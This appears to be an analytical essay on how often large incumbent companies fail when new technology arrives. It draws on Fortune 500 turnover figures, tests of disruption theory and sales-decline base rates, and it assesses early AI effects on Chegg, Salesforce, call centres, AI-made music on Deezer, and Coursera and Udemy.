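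The opposite case usually rests on a figure from the technology research firm Constellation Research, which announced in 2014 that 52% of the Fortune 500 had gone since 2000. Hoffman (2025) used a version of this figure in *Half of the Fortune 500 are gone since 2000* to warn chief executives that with AI "there won't be time to recover".

| Count | List examined | Event counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
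| Birkinshaw | 2020 | Entry by companies that did not exist in 1995 | 17 (3.4%) |
| *The Economist* | 2023 | Entry by companies created after 1990 | 52 (10.4%) |
| Constellation Research | 2000 | Exit by early 2014 through bankruptcy, acquisition or closure | 52% (260) |

Many companies can drop off a list of large companies even when few young ones join it, because older companies can take the empty places. In Birkinshaw's figures, 198 of the 500 companies on the 1995 list were still on it in 2020, so 302 (60%) had left. Companies that already existed in 1995 and had since grown took 231 of those places. Spin-offs and restructured businesses took 54, and new companies took 17, or 3.4% of the full list.

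Few of the departures were bankruptcies. Birkinshaw counts 35, or 7% of the 1995 list, and puts 256 companies in a single group that had merged, been sold or become too small for the list. These figures leave 11 companies unexplained. The group of 256 mixes outcomes as different as selling at a high price and shrinking for 20 years.

The count of 35 bankruptcies is probably too low by the definitions used here. Birkinshaw's groups don't seem to overlap, so the 198 companies that stayed would include any that went bankrupt and recovered, as General Motors, Delta, United, American Airlines and the utility PG&E did. Adding these five gives at least 40 bankruptcies, or 8%.

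The number of newcomers is also a poor measure of the harm they did. Craigslist took a large part of newspapers' classified advertising, but its revenue was far too small for the Fortune 500. Birkinshaw concedes in London Business School's *The truth about disruption for big business* that hotel chains such as Hilton, though still in good shape, have lost growth to Airbnb and profit margin to booking websites.

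Different definitions probably explain much of the gap between 17 and 52. In that earlier article, Birkinshaw found 63 companies on the list with a founding date of 1994 or later, but only 14 had started from nothing. Most of the 63 were spin-offs or mergers of older businesses, such as Hewlett Packard Enterprise, and *The Economist* may have included some of these. The number of true newcomers is also rising. It had reached 27 by 2025, ten more than five years earlier, according to Management Today's *Established companies are way more resilient than people give them credit for*.

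The new companies are concentrated in a few sectors. In Birkinshaw's earlier count, 100 companies on the list were in technology, retail and media, and 23 of them dated from 1994 or later, including spin-offs. Of the other 400 companies, 40 were that new, and 14 of those were energy companies that had split up or reorganised for financial reasons. A rate for the whole list therefore averages sectors that the internet transformed with sectors such as household products, where the leading companies are much the same as in the 1970s.

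### The source of the 52% claim

Hoffman, who runs a consultancy, gives no source for the statement that more than half of the companies "no longer exist". In *Digital disruption has only just begun*, Pierre Nanterme, then chief executive of the consultancy Accenture, called new digital business models the main reason for the disappearances, also without a source. Capgemini's *When Digital Disruption Strikes* has a footnote citing Wang (2014), *Constellation's 2014 Outlook on Dominating Digital Business Disruption*.

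The summary of that report, Constellation Research's *Sneak Peeks From Constellation's Futurist Framework And 2014 Outlook On Digital Disruption*, presents the number in a chart titled "Digital Disruption Has Demolished 52% of the Fortune 500 Since 2000". The summary contains no list of the companies, no method and no evidence that digital technology was the cause. The definition had changed by 2015, when Wang's book gave 52% as the share that had merged, been acquired, gone bankrupt "or fallen off the list", according to Morris's *R “Ray” Wang*.

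The wider definition is much more plausible, so the 52% probably covers all companies that left the list, many of which still exist. Birkinshaw's figures imply that 60% of companies left the list for any reason in 25 years. At a steady rate, about 40% would leave in 14 years, including companies that merely shrank or grew too slowly. For 52% to have gone bankrupt, closed or been bought between 2000 and early 2014, large companies would have had to disappear much faster than they did over the longer period.

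Capgemini's report repeats the 52% on its first page, but its own data are more useful. Capgemini chose ten leading companies in each of ten industries that digital technology had disrupted, including music, photography, news and travel. According to the report, 16 of these 100 companies went bankrupt and the other 84 kept or improved their market position. The second figure is hard to accept, because it implies that no company survived but lost ground, as most newspaper publishers did. The bankruptcy rate is more believable. It is about twice the rate for the 1995 Fortune 500, even though Capgemini chose companies that had led their industries for over two decades, which may have favoured strong ones.

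### Turnover over a century

Longer records show how much the displacement rate depends on whether mergers count as failures. The Foundation for Economic Education (FEE, 2019) found that 52 companies from the first Fortune 500, in 1955, were still on the list in 2019, a survival rate of 10.4% if leaving the list for any reason, including a merger, counts as failure.

Ma, Pugsley and colleagues (2025), in *Superstar Firms Through the Generations*, looked for companies from the same 1955 list among the 1,000 largest companies of 2018. They found 21% under their own identity and another 21% as part of a company that had bought them. Using the broader 2018 list doubles the survival rate, and counting traceable successors doubles it again, to 42%. Counting some of the acquired companies as survivors is generous. For example, U.S. Steel bought National Steel out of bankruptcy.

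FEE's figure corresponds to an average exit rate of 3.5% a year over 64 years, and Birkinshaw's to 3.6% a year between 1995 and 2020. The two are not strictly comparable, because the 1955 list covered only manufacturing and mining, but they provide no evidence that large companies lost their places faster in the internet era.

Ma and colleagues also looked up when each company began. The largest American manufacturers of 1917, 1955 and 2018 mostly date from between 1880 and 1920, but the rankings of individual companies changed a great deal. Of the 388 industrial companies on the 2018 list, 137 began in those decades, but only 50 of these had been among the top 388 in 1955. The other 87 joined the top 388 after 1955. An incumbent is therefore quite likely to lose its place to a company about as old as itself.

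The 1917 list is a reason not to treat the internet era as typical. The median age of the 500 largest industrial companies was then about 30, so around half had started since the late 1880s. In 2020, only 3.4% of the Fortune 500 were less than 25 years old. A forecaster who used electricity and mass production as the precedent for a new technology would therefore expect many more young companies among the largest than one who used the internet. But the young companies on the 1917 list had not necessarily displaced older ones, because some, such as carmakers and electrical manufacturers, sold products that hardly existed a generation earlier.

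Ma and colleagues explain the older pattern with a mathematical model in which a production method suited to very large firms becomes cheaper to adopt between 1860 and 1900. New firms that adopt it early keep getting better with experience, which protects them from later rivals. The model reproduces the ages of the largest manufacturers well, but it assumes that existing firms are too rigid to switch, so it can't be used as evidence that they were. Retail and wholesale never had such a dominant generation. Their largest companies were 60 to 70 years old on average each time they were measured.

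### Disruption theory and its 77 cases

Lists of large companies show how many disappeared but not why. The best-known explanation is the theory of disruptive innovation, which Clayton Christensen set out in *The Innovator's Dilemma* (1997). A disruptive product is at first worse by the standards of the incumbents' best customers, but it is cheaper, simpler or more convenient. It sells to people whom the incumbents serve badly or not at all. The incumbents keep improving their products for their most profitable customers, until they are better than most people need. The newcomer's product improves too, and eventually it is good enough to take the main market.

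Christensen and his co-author Michael Raynor illustrated the theory with dozens of examples. Andrew King and Baljir Baatartogtokh tested 77 of them in *How Useful Is the Theory of Disruptive Innovation?* (MIT Sloan Management Review, 2015). They asked 79 experts, such as industry historians or professors who had studied the industry, the same questions and did not mention disruption until the end. If experts on the same case disagreed, they counted the answer that favoured the theory.

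| Element of the theory | Cases with this element, out of 77 |
|---|---|
| Incumbents were improving their products | 53 |
| The improvements went beyond what customers needed | 17 |
| Incumbents were able to respond | 47 |
| Incumbents floundered because of the innovation | 48 |
| All four | 7 |

"Floundered" could mean losing a significant share of the market, which is much milder than bankruptcy. The theory also holds that incumbents could have responded but failed to, while the survey covered only whether they could have. In the 47 cases, incumbents could have made a simpler, cheaper and profitable product, and no law or contract stopped them. Some of them may have done so.

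The result that attracted most attention was that seven of the 77 cases met all four elements. The second element, excessive improvement, limited that number to at most 17. Experts found it difficult to say what excessive improvement would mean in some industries, and one asked whether surgery had gone too far by offering "too little risk of death". If the four elements were independent, four or five cases would have met all of them by chance, so seven is weak evidence that the elements tend to occur together.

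In the 29 cases where incumbents did not flounder, the new product often helped them or served other customers. Credit scoring made lending easier for existing banks, and department stores coexisted with catalogues. Sometimes the new technology lost to the old one. Christensen and Raynor predicted in 2003 that ultrasound would displace X-rays and other radiation imaging, but those methods improved faster.

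King and Baatartogtokh also found causes that have little to do with managers' mistakes. In at least 30% of cases, a new opportunity attracted so many start-ups that one of them was likely to find the best business model. If five incumbents and 95 start-ups are all equally likely to find it, a start-up will do so 95% of the time. In at least 40% of cases, changes in the economics of large-scale production left room for fewer companies. For instance, when railways could carry chilled beef across the country, a few large meatpackers replaced local slaughterhouses.

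### Objections to the test

In 2016 the journal published *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, a set of replies by Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere, Martin Bienenstock and Ezra Zuckerman. Vázquez Sampere, a business professor, objected that the theory has more than four elements, that more than 40 earlier articles had tested or challenged it, and that 79 experts were too few for 77 industries. Bienenstock, a lawyer, also rejected the conclusions. Zuckerman, of MIT, asked whether both sides were overlooking the theory's most important parts.

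Having roughly one expert per case is a weakness, because most answers depended on a single person's judgement. This matters more for floundering, which the experts found in 48 of the 77 cases, than for excessive improvement, where they answered no in 60. If five of the yes answers on floundering were wrong, the rate would be 56% instead of 62%. King was also not a neutral judge, as he had already published two articles critical of the theory with Christopher Tucci, according to Tuck School of Business' *Deflating Disruption Theory*.

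The economist Joshua Gans thought the test took Christensen too literally. In Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*, he argued that the first element only identifies the cases to which the theory applies, and that the 24 cases without improving incumbents should be dropped because the theory is about well-run companies. He considered excessive improvement a side issue, since a company can serve its present customers perfectly and still get into trouble. He also wanted to replace floundering with a stricter outcome, a blow from which the company never recovers.

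Gans's version would produce a different rate, but the table's totals leave it very uncertain. Between 24 and 48 of the 53 remaining cases (45% to 91%) must have involved floundering. His stricter definition of failure would then lower the rate by an unknown amount.

One of the study's two authors replied below Gans's post that excessive improvement could not be set aside, because in Christensen's account it gives the newcomer an opening. He also pointed out that Christensen and Raynor had picked all 77 cases themselves, so the test was unusually favourable to the theory. I find this persuasive as a defence of the study, but the way the cases were picked is also the main reason not to use the results as a base rate.

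### Selection on the outcome

Incumbents floundered in 48 of the 77 cases, or 62%, but that share probably overstates how often they flounder when a new technology arrives. The cases come from books about the failure of established companies, so a new technology that incumbents absorbed without trouble had little chance of being included.

An invented example shows how large the error can be. Suppose new technologies threaten 400 industries, and incumbents flounder in 80 of them, or 20%. Someone writing a book about failure includes 48 of those 80 industries and 29 of the other 320, perhaps because the outcome in those 29 was still unclear at the time. Incumbents then flounder in 48 of the book's 77 cases, or 62%. That is about three times the true rate, even though the book may describe every case accurately.

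The size of the error depends on how much more likely the writer was to include a failure than a non-failure. If that ratio is k, then

true odds of floundering = odds in the book / k

The odds in the book are 48 to 29, or about 1.66. In the example, the writer included 60% of the failures and 9% of the other cases, so k is 6.6.

| How much more likely a failure was to be included (k) | True rate if the book's rate is 62% |
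|---|---|
| Equally likely | 62% |
| 2 times | 45% |
| 5 times | 25% |
| 10 times | 14% |

Nobody knows the value of k for Christensen and Raynor's books. Collecting more cases in the same way would narrow the confidence interval around 62% without bringing the estimate closer to the true rate. The remedy, as with the ten retailers of 1995, is to list the cases before looking up their outcomes.

Even if the 77 cases had been perfectly sampled, they would not give a bankruptcy rate for companies, because each case is a market rather than a company and the cases share no common time span. They also include community colleges, postal services and bazaars, and about 9% concern non-profit organisations or regulated utilities.

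### Disk drives and radical innovations

Christensen's original evidence came from a nearly complete list of computer disk drive makers. *The Innovator's Dilemma* counts 17 firms in the industry in 1976. By 1995, all but IBM (94%) had failed or been acquired. Christensen attributed this to the firms listening to their customers. Makers of large computers wanted more storage, so drive manufacturers neglected the smaller drives that suited new kinds of computer, and start-ups sold those instead.

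The same book reports that another 129 firms entered the industry in those years and 109 of them (84%) failed, though people quote this figure less often. With only 17 incumbents, the difference between this rate and the incumbents' 94% could easily be chance. The newcomers had also had less time in which to fail. Most firms in both groups failed, but the 94% on its own makes the risk look specific to incumbents.

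Seagate, a leading drive maker, fit the theory for a while. It was slow to see the value of 3.5-inch drives and temporarily lost its lead, but an expert told King and Baatartogtokh that Seagate and its rivals usually responded well to such threats. Christensen's forecast for the industry failed. He and Joseph Bower warned in 1995 that companies were ignoring 1.8-inch drives and would be displaced by newcomers. When a manager at the drive maker Conner disagreed, they answered that he was making the mistake they had described. The 1.8-inch drive later disappeared, while the 2.5-inch and 3.5-inch formats remained.

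In *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, Mitsuru Igami (2017) examined why incumbents were slower than newcomers to adopt the 3.5-inch hard drive. A new product that earns $12 million is worth that much to a start-up, but only $2 million to an incumbent if it destroys $10 million of the incumbent's existing profit. Igami modeled competition between drive makers from 1981 to 1998 and estimated how incumbents would have behaved without this loss. The loss of existing profit explained at least 57% of the difference in innovation between incumbents and newcomers. Incumbents had lower innovation costs than newcomers, so a lack of ability did not hold them back.

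This result changes the advice drawn from the history more than it changes the base rate. If incumbents delay because they have correctly calculated their gains, telling their managers to pay attention will not make them move faster. Delaying can also earn shareholders more, even when the company loses market share.

In *The Incumbent's Curse?*, Rajesh Chandy and Gerard Tellis (2000) traced 64 radical innovations in household goods and office products to the firms that introduced them. Starting from innovations kept them from selecting incumbents that had failed. Small firms and newcomers had the advantage before the Second World War, but large firms and incumbents introduced most of the innovations after it. This contradicts the common belief that large companies leave radical ideas to outsiders. It doesn't show that incumbents profit from those ideas, since a company can be hurt by a technology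 it introduced, as Kodak was. The sample also leaves out inventions that never reached the market.

### How often large companies lose much of their sales

Sales figures give a base rate that does not depend on anyone's opinion of what counts as disruption. Mauboussin, Callahan and Majd (2016), in *The Base Rate Book*, calculated the inflation-adjusted sales growth of the world's 1,000 largest companies by market value from 1950 to 2015. They grouped the results by average annual growth. A company whose sales fall by 10% a year loses 41% of them over five years (1 − 0.9⁵).

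| Average fall per year | Total loss over 5 years | Share of cases | Total loss over 10 years | Share of cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than 5% | More than 23% | 7.0% | More than 40% | 4.5% |
| More than 10% | More than 41% | 2.8% | More than 65% | 1.3% |
| More than 15% | More than 56% | 1.2% | More than 80% | 0.4% |

Large losses are therefore rare among large companies. About one in 35 lost more than 41% of its sales in five years, and about one in 22 lost more than 40% in ten years. The combined revenue of Sears and Kmart fell by about 11% a year between 2006 and 2017, which puts them among the worst 1.3%.

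High sales did not protect companies from decline. Among companies with yearly sales of $7–12 billion, 6.1% lost more than 40% in ten years, compared with 1.4% of those with sales below $325 million. This doesn't mean that small companies are safer in general, because a company with such low sales is usually among the world's 1,000 most valuable only if investors expect it to grow fast.

The figures include only companies that lasted the whole period, so they leave out those that went bankrupt or were sold along the way. Mauboussin and colleagues call this bias modest, but it may matter more for steep declines than for average growth. Suppose 200 of 1,000 companies disappear within ten years. At the table's rate of 4.5%, 36 of the remaining 800 lose more than 40% of their sales. If a quarter of the missing companies had also been losing sales at that rate, the total would be 86 of the original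 1,000, or 8.6%, almost double the rate in the table.

The number of cases, 41,645 for the ten-year figures, also makes the rates look more precise than they are. The ten-year periods overlap, so one company's collapse can be counted several times from different starting years. The sales figures are not adjusted for businesses bought or sold, so a healthy company that spins off half its operations is recorded as being in steep decline, and buying a competitor can hide a failing company's falling sales.

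Past rates may also be too low for companies whose main assets are software, patents or knowledge. Such assets are cheap to copy and can lose their value quickly when something better appears. In *The Impact of Intangibles on Base Rates*, Mauboussin and Callahan (2021) expected these companies to grow faster and decline more steeply. Revenue at BlackBerry, the phone maker, fell by 26.7% a year for ten years, a total loss of more than 95%. In the earlier data, revenue fell by more than 25% a year in only 15 of the 41,645 ten-year cases.

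To test the idea, they compared American companies between 1984 and 2020. The standard deviation of five-year sales growth, which measures how widely companies' yearly growth rates differ, was 30.6 percentage points in healthcare, the industry most dependent on such assets, compared with 16.5 in technology and 13.1 in manufacturing.

However, healthcare's wide spread comes mostly from small companies. The table compares the same measure by companies' initial sales.

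| Yearly sales at the start | Healthcare | Technology | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1 billion | 35.1 | 17.5 | 15.8 |
| $5–10 billion | 7.9 | 13.1 | 9.7 |
| $10–25 billion | 7.0 | 9.6 | 8.8 |
| $50–100 billion | 7.4 | 10.4 | 12.0 |

Large healthcare companies had more predictable sales than large manufacturers. Technology companies' sales varied more than manufacturers' in the first three bands, but the gap was small at $10–25 billion and reversed in the top band. The top band has only about 50 cases each for healthcare and technology, so its figures are uncertain. Still, the data are little reason to raise the expected rate of decline for a very large company just because it sells software.

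All these rates cover companies in general, most of which faced no serious technological threat in a given decade, but they can still limit the rate for companies that did. Assuming every sales loss of more than 40% happened to a threatened company, 45% of threatened companies had such a loss if one company in ten was threatened, and 15% did if three in ten were. These are upper limits because falling oil prices, recessions and spin-offs also reduce sales. Using 8.6% instead of 4.5%, to allow for companies that disappeared, raises the limits to 86% and 29%. The estimate for a threatened company therefore depends heavily on how many companies a forecaster thinks were threatened, which the sales figures do not show.

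## What has happened to companies exposed to AI so far

Some companies now blame AI for their losses. The clearest case is Chegg, an American homework-help company whose subscribers pay a monthly fee to look up worked answers to textbook questions or submit new ones. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answers many of the same questions for free.

### Chegg's revenue

Chegg (2022) reported revenue of $207.5 million for the last quarter of 2021, its highest ever. By the third quarter of 2026, quarterly revenue had fallen to $46.5 million, according to EconoTimes' *Chegg Projects Fourth-Quarter Revenue of $38 Million to $40 Million* (2026).

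| Quarter | Revenue | Change from a year earlier |
|---|---|---|
| Q4 2021 | $207.5 million | |
| Q4 2022 | $205.2 million | −1% |
| Q1 2023 | $187.6 million | −7% |
| Q4 2024 | $143.5 million | −24% |
| Q3 2025 | $77.7 million | −43% |
| Q2 2026 | $51.9 million | −51% |
| Q3 2026 | $46.5 million | −40% |

Chegg's quarterly revenue has fallen 78% from its peak, or about 81% after inflation if consumer prices rose by roughly a fifth. The comparison is slightly unfair because the third quarter includes the summer holidays. But Chegg expects only $38–40 million for the last quarter of 2026, about 81% less than in the same quarter of 2021 before adjusting for inflation. That is an average fall of 28% a year, close to the rate at which Fujifilm's film sales fell after 2005.

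Chegg's revenue peaked a year before ChatGPT came out, so AI did not start the decline. The company had grown quickly while the pandemic kept students at home. In November 2021 its shares lost almost half their value in one day, after it blamed a weak forecast on falling college enrolment. Revenue from subscriptions, the part of the business that competes with ChatGPT, held up longer. Chegg (2023) reported that it grew 4% in the last quarter of 2022, to $177.5 million. It shrank by 3% in the next quarter, so the lag between ChatGPT's release and the fall in subscription revenue was close to zero, as it was for record companies after Napster.

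Chegg's investors reacted before most of the damage was done. In May 2023 Chegg (2023) announced that student interest in ChatGPT had surged since March and was slowing new sign-ups. The shares fell by more than 49% the next day, according to Fortune (2023), although revenue was down only 7%. Nearly two thirds of that decline came from outside the subscription business, largely because Chegg had handed its textbook operation to a partner and now recorded only a share of the sales. Investors were pricing in how ChatGPT might affect later quarters, which turned out to be very bad.

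### How chatbots and search answers cut the number of customers

Many of Chegg's customers used to come through Google. A student would search for a homework question, find a Chegg page with the same question, and subscribe to see the answer. Now students can ask ChatGPT instead of searching. Those who still search may see an AI Overview, Google's AI-generated summary above the links, and have no reason to click on Chegg's page.

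Both reduce the number of new subscribers more than they drive away existing ones, which made the company's loyalty figures misleading. Chegg told investors in 2023 that retention was very strong, and retention even improved slightly during 2024. But the number of subscribers in the last quarter of 2024 was 3.6 million, down 21% in a year. The arithmetic of a monthly subscription explains how both can be true:

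subscribers next month = share who stay × subscribers now + new sign-ups

Suppose a service has 4 million subscribers. Each month 20% of them leave and 800,000 people sign up, so the total stays the same. Then a free rival halves the number of sign-ups.

| Months after sign-ups halve | Share who stay each month | Subscribers | Total fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 80% | 4.0 million | |
| 1 | 80% | 3.6 million | 10% |
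| 3 | 80% | 3.0 million | 24% |
| 6 | 80% | 2.5 million | 37% |
| 12 | 80% | 2.1 million | 47% |

The service ends up with half as many customers, though the customers it has are as loyal as before. The decline takes about a year, so first-quarter revenue greatly understates it.

Chegg put most of the blame on Google. In its results for 2024, Chegg (2025) said visits from non-subscribers were down 49% in January 2025, compared with 8% in the second quarter of 2024. It announced a lawsuit against Google on the same day, and its chief executive said the company would not have needed to consider a sale if Google had not launched AI Overviews.

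The timing is consistent with Chegg losing visitors to Google's AI Overviews, to chatbots, or to both. Google launched AI Overviews for American users in May 2024, the same week OpenAI announced that it would make its newest model, GPT-4o, available for free. Some of the lost visitors must have gone straight to a chatbot. Chegg also had a legal reason to emphasize AI Overviews, since it could sue Google over them. Google replied that AI Overviews send visitors to "a greater diversity of sites", according to NBC Connecticut, but that could be true even if Chegg lost half its visitors.

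The courts have not settled what caused Chegg's losses. On 30 September 2026, federal judge Amit Mehta ruled for Google in Chegg's case and in a similar one from the magazine publisher Penske. *Are AI Overviews killing websites?* (Rao, 2026) reports Mehta's observation that the claims rested on an "expectation" and not on an agreement with Google. That observation concerns what Google owed Chegg and has little to do with how many students stopped visiting. By late 2026 Chegg was blaming both lost traffic and the wider use of free and paid AI services. Nobody outside the company has the data to work out how much of the loss came from each.

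Chegg also lost advertising revenue as visits to its pages fell. Students kept much of the money that Chegg lost, just as advertisers kept much of the money that newspapers lost to Craigslist. Some students now pay for a chatbot, but they use it for much more than homework.

### Assets, layoffs and a change of business

In 2023 Chegg believed it had strong complementary assets. It had a network of 150,000 experts and a large archive of answers, and it was building a study assistant with OpenAI that would draw on both. Chegg's own research found that 85% of students would prefer human experts to be involved in their study support. Such a survey is a poor guide to sales unless it also measures what students would pay when the alternative is free.

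Chegg's archive held 135 million questions and answers by the time of the lawsuit, but it did not protect the company the way copyright eventually protected record companies. Spotify needed licences for its songs, whereas a chatbot can write a new solution to a calculus problem without copying Chegg's. If both solutions are right, they are worth about the same to a student.

By early 2025, AI had also cut Chegg's cost of producing content by more than 70%. But the same technology let students get answers without any publisher, so the saving was less of an advantage than if only Chegg had had it. A fall in costs helps an incumbent only if its prices and sales fall by less than its costs.

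Chegg laid off more than 700 people in two rounds in 2024 and another 22% of its staff in May 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *EdTech Giant Chegg Slashes 45% of Workforce as AI Upends Business*. *Chegg’s CEO once said he’s the ‘poster child’ for AI shock* (Lutz, 2025) reports that in October 2025 the company announced it would cut another 388 jobs, about 45% of those that remained. If hiring between the two 2025 cuts was negligible, together they removed about 57% of the jobs Chegg had before May.

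Chegg (2025) announced in its third-quarter results that it would run homework help for cash and invest in Chegg Skilling, which teaches languages and job skills, mainly through employers. It expected Skilling to grow by more than 10% a year, helped by companies' need to train staff to use AI. A year later, Skilling's quarterly revenue had fallen 6% to $16.4 million, and revenue from homework help and other academic services had halved from $60.2 million to $30.0 million.

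Chegg had already changed its plan by then. Chegg (2026) said it aimed to be an "employability platform", and in September it opened the site Internships.com. StockStory's *Chegg (NYSE:CHGG) Surprises With Q2 CY2026 Sales But Stock Drops* (2026) reported that second-quarter revenue had fallen by 50.7%, a smaller drop than expected.

Chegg counts as a survivor that has restructured, and bankruptcy does not look close. Its cash and investments fell from $528 million at the end of 2024 to $44 million in September 2026, mostly because it repaid debt. Net of debt, it had $42 million at the first date and about $44 million at the second, when it had no convertible notes left to repay. Sears and several newspaper chains entered their worst years with heavy debts, but Chegg can shrink for some time without a lender forcing it into bankruptcy. However, it lost $4.7 million in the third quarter and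 has little left to spend on a third new business.

### The software sell-off of February 2026

In February 2026 share prices fell at much larger companies whose revenue was still growing. The sell-off came days after the AI company Anthropic released add-ons, at the end of January, that let its Claude agent do legal, sales and other office work. It also hit publishers of legal data. Thomson Reuters, which sells legal research, lost more than a tenth of its value in one day.

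Investors had several reasons to worry. Companies usually pay for business software by the number of employees who use it, so a customer that replaces some of its staff with AI agents needs fewer licences. AI also makes it cheaper for a customer to write its own software, or for a start-up to copy an established product. None of this had affected the software companies' accounts much yet.

The Goldman Sachs strategist who compared software with newspapers also used tobacco as a precedent. American cigarette makers faced enormous lawsuits in the late 1990s, and in 1998 the largest companies agreed to pay 46 states more than $200 billion over 25 years. Shares in Philip Morris, the market leader, lost over half their value between late 1998 and early 2000. But smokers kept buying cigarettes at higher prices, and the shares recovered.

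Goldman inferred from the two cases that share prices stabilize when earnings do. It did not forecast that software shares would fall by 95%, as newspaper shares had between 2002 and 2009, or estimate how many software companies would fail. The two precedents are a weak basis for such an estimate, since investors who held on did very well in one industry and lost nearly everything in the other.

The rule is hard to use even for timing, because it is based on a small sample of two industries and investors can't tell that earnings have settled until some time afterwards. It is harder still to apply to companies whose earnings have not fallen, because there is no decline for investors to see end.

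The 95% loss also reflects the financial crisis, since the period measured ends in 2009, and the heavy debt of many newspaper companies, as well as lost advertising. Suppose a company is worth $100 million and owes $60 million, so its shares are worth $40 million. If the business loses 38% of its value, falling to $62 million, the shares fall 95%, to $2 million. With no debt, the shares would have fallen 38%.

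### Salesforce's growth and its share price

Salesforce, which sells software for managing customers and sales, is one of the largest companies caught in the sell-off. In mid-2026 it reported revenue growth of 13%, although its shares had fallen by more than a third.

Part of that growth came from Salesforce's purchase of Informatica, a data management company, which it completed in November 2025 for about $8 billion. Informatica's revenue was roughly $1.64 billion in 2024, or $410 million a quarter. Salesforce's quarterly revenue was about $10 billion in mid-2025, so adding Informatica at its old size would raise growth by about four percentage points. That leaves growth of around 9% for the rest of the company. Changes in exchange rates could move that figure by a point or two.

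Salesforce had been growing by 8–10% a year in mid-2025, so its existing business had barely slowed. Year-on-year comparisons will be simpler from the quarter beginning in November 2026, because both years' figures will include Informatica for nearly the whole quarter.

These results don't show that investors were wrong, because software revenue responds slowly when customers leave. Suppose every customer signs a three-year contract, and equal numbers of contracts end each month. From today, a fifth of customers leave when their contracts run out. After a year, only a third of the contracts have come up for renewal, so revenue is running 6.7% lower. The full 20% fall takes three years. If the company raises its prices by 7% in the first year, the increase offsets almost all of that year's fall.

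Nor does a fall of a third in the share price mean that investors expected revenue to shrink. A common formula values a company as

value = next year's cash profit / (required return − growth rate)

The formula assumes that profit grows at the same rate forever. With a required return of 9% and growth of 6%, the company is worth 33 times next year's profit. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 4.5%, it is worth 22 times, a third less. A small change in expectations about the distant future is enough to explain the drop, and a few quarters of results cannot show whether the new expectations are right.

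Chegg and Salesforce are also very different tests of investors' judgement. Chegg's shares collapsed after its managers said that ChatGPT was taking customers. Investors in Salesforce and other software companies acted on what AI might do, and the same news moved the shares of many companies whose exposure to AI varied widely.

### Call centres

Chatbots have long seemed well suited to call centre work. Revelio Labs, a workforce data firm, found in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026) that worldwide call centre employment was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. The decline began in rich countries, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. Employment has fallen by roughly 2% a year, compared with 7% a year for American newspaper jobs after 2005.

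The count is global, so companies moving work between countries doesn't distort it. It still doesn't isolate AI's effect, since customers were also doing more for themselves in apps and on websites. Some workers found other jobs. In the middle-income countries that Revelio Labs studied, half of those who changed jobs went to other customer service, sales or office work, usually for lower pay.

The decline is uneven. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers at contact centres and related firms in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). The association represents employers and covers more than call centres, but its count can be right despite the overall decline if the Philippines is taking a larger share of a shrinking total.

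Job losses are also weak evidence of how the companies are doing, since a 5% fall in jobs could accompany rising or falling profits. A call centre operator that charges by the hour loses revenue when software handles a call, but one that charges for each problem solved may earn more because it no longer pays someone to solve it.

### Music made by AI

Deezer, a French streaming service, reported in *AI music toggle lets users filter content* (2026) that it was receiving nearly 90,000 fully AI-generated tracks a day. These tracks made up more than half of new uploads on peak days, but only 1–3% of what people played.

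Deezer judged up to 85% of the streams of AI-generated tracks in 2025 to be fraudulent, meaning that someone used software to play the tracks and collect royalties. If the same share applied in 2026, genuine streams of AI-generated tracks would make up between 0.15% and 0.45% of all streams.

The effect on other musicians' income is correspondingly small. Streaming services typically divide a pool of royalties among tracks according to their share of streams. If AI-made tracks had 2% of streams, they would earn $2 million from a $100 million pool. If the service detected and excluded the 85% of those streams that are fraudulent, they would earn about $300,000.

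Deezer labels AI-made tracks and keeps them out of its recommendations, so its figures do not measure what listeners would choose without those policies. AI-made tracks could have a much higher share on a service that promoted them, perhaps because they were cheaper to license. For now, the number of uploads mostly reflects how easy it has become to make a track. A forecaster who mistook "more than half of uploads" for market share would overstate the threat to record companies at least seventeenfold.

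### Coursera and Udemy

Coursera and Udemy, two of the largest sellers of online courses, agreed in December 2025 to merge and completed the deal in 2026. The combined company's revenue for its first full quarter was $377 million, 94% more than Coursera alone reported a year earlier (Edgeman, 2026, *Coursera Q3 Earnings Call Highlights*).

Almost all of that increase came from adding Udemy's revenue. A 94% rise to $377 million implies that Coursera alone had revenue of about $194 million in the third quarter of 2025. Udemy had about $196 million in the same quarter, so the combined business shrank by about 3%, from $390 million to $377 million.

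Coursera's managers said that demand from individual learners was below their ambitions, and its shares fell because of a weak forecast, according to StockStory's *Coursera (NYSE:COUR) exceeds Q3 2026 expectations but stock drops on weak guidance* (2026). It is unclear how much of this is due to AI. A chatbot can teach someone to use a spreadsheet, but it cannot award a certificate from a well-known university, and companies also buy courses about AI. Coursera and Udemy had also already slowed after the pandemic, as Chegg had. Under the definitions used here, Udemy has survived through a successor and both companies have restructured.

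### Why four years cannot give a survival rate

These cases yield numbers of different kinds, and averaging them would make no sense.

| Case | What the figure measures | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Chegg | Revenue | 78% below its peak |
| Salesforce | Revenue | Up 13%, or about 9% without Informatica |
| Salesforce | Investors' expectations | Shares down by more than a third |
| Call centres | Jobs | 5.3% below their peak |
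| AI-made music on Deezer | Output | More than half of uploads on peak days |
| AI-made music on Deezer | Use | 1–3% of streams |
| Coursera and Udemy | Revenue | Up 94%, or down about 3% counting both companies in both years |

Three or four years of data are not yet enough to calculate a survival rate for companies exposed to AI. All the companies named in the table are still operating or have a successor, but the same was true of nearly all the incumbents in the older cases at the same stage. The film, music and retail sections followed four makers of photographic film, five record companies and the ten largest American retailers of 1995. None of these 19 companies had gone bankrupt four years after Apple's first digital camera, Napster and Amazon respectively.

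After four years, a forecaster could have calculated a bankruptcy rate of 0% for the 19 companies, with a 95% confidence interval of 0% to 18%. Four of them went bankrupt later: Kmart after about seven years, Kodak after almost 18, Sears after 23 and JCPenney after 25. The eventual rate of 21% is outside the interval. A larger sample would not have helped, because the companies would still have had only four years to fail.

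AI may affect incumbents faster than those technologies did. Anyone with an internet connection could use ChatGPT the day it launched, and Chegg lost a larger share of its revenue in five years than Kodak lost in ten. But Chegg is the best-known company hurt by AI so far, as Kodak was the best-known company hurt by digital cameras, and people single it out because it did badly.

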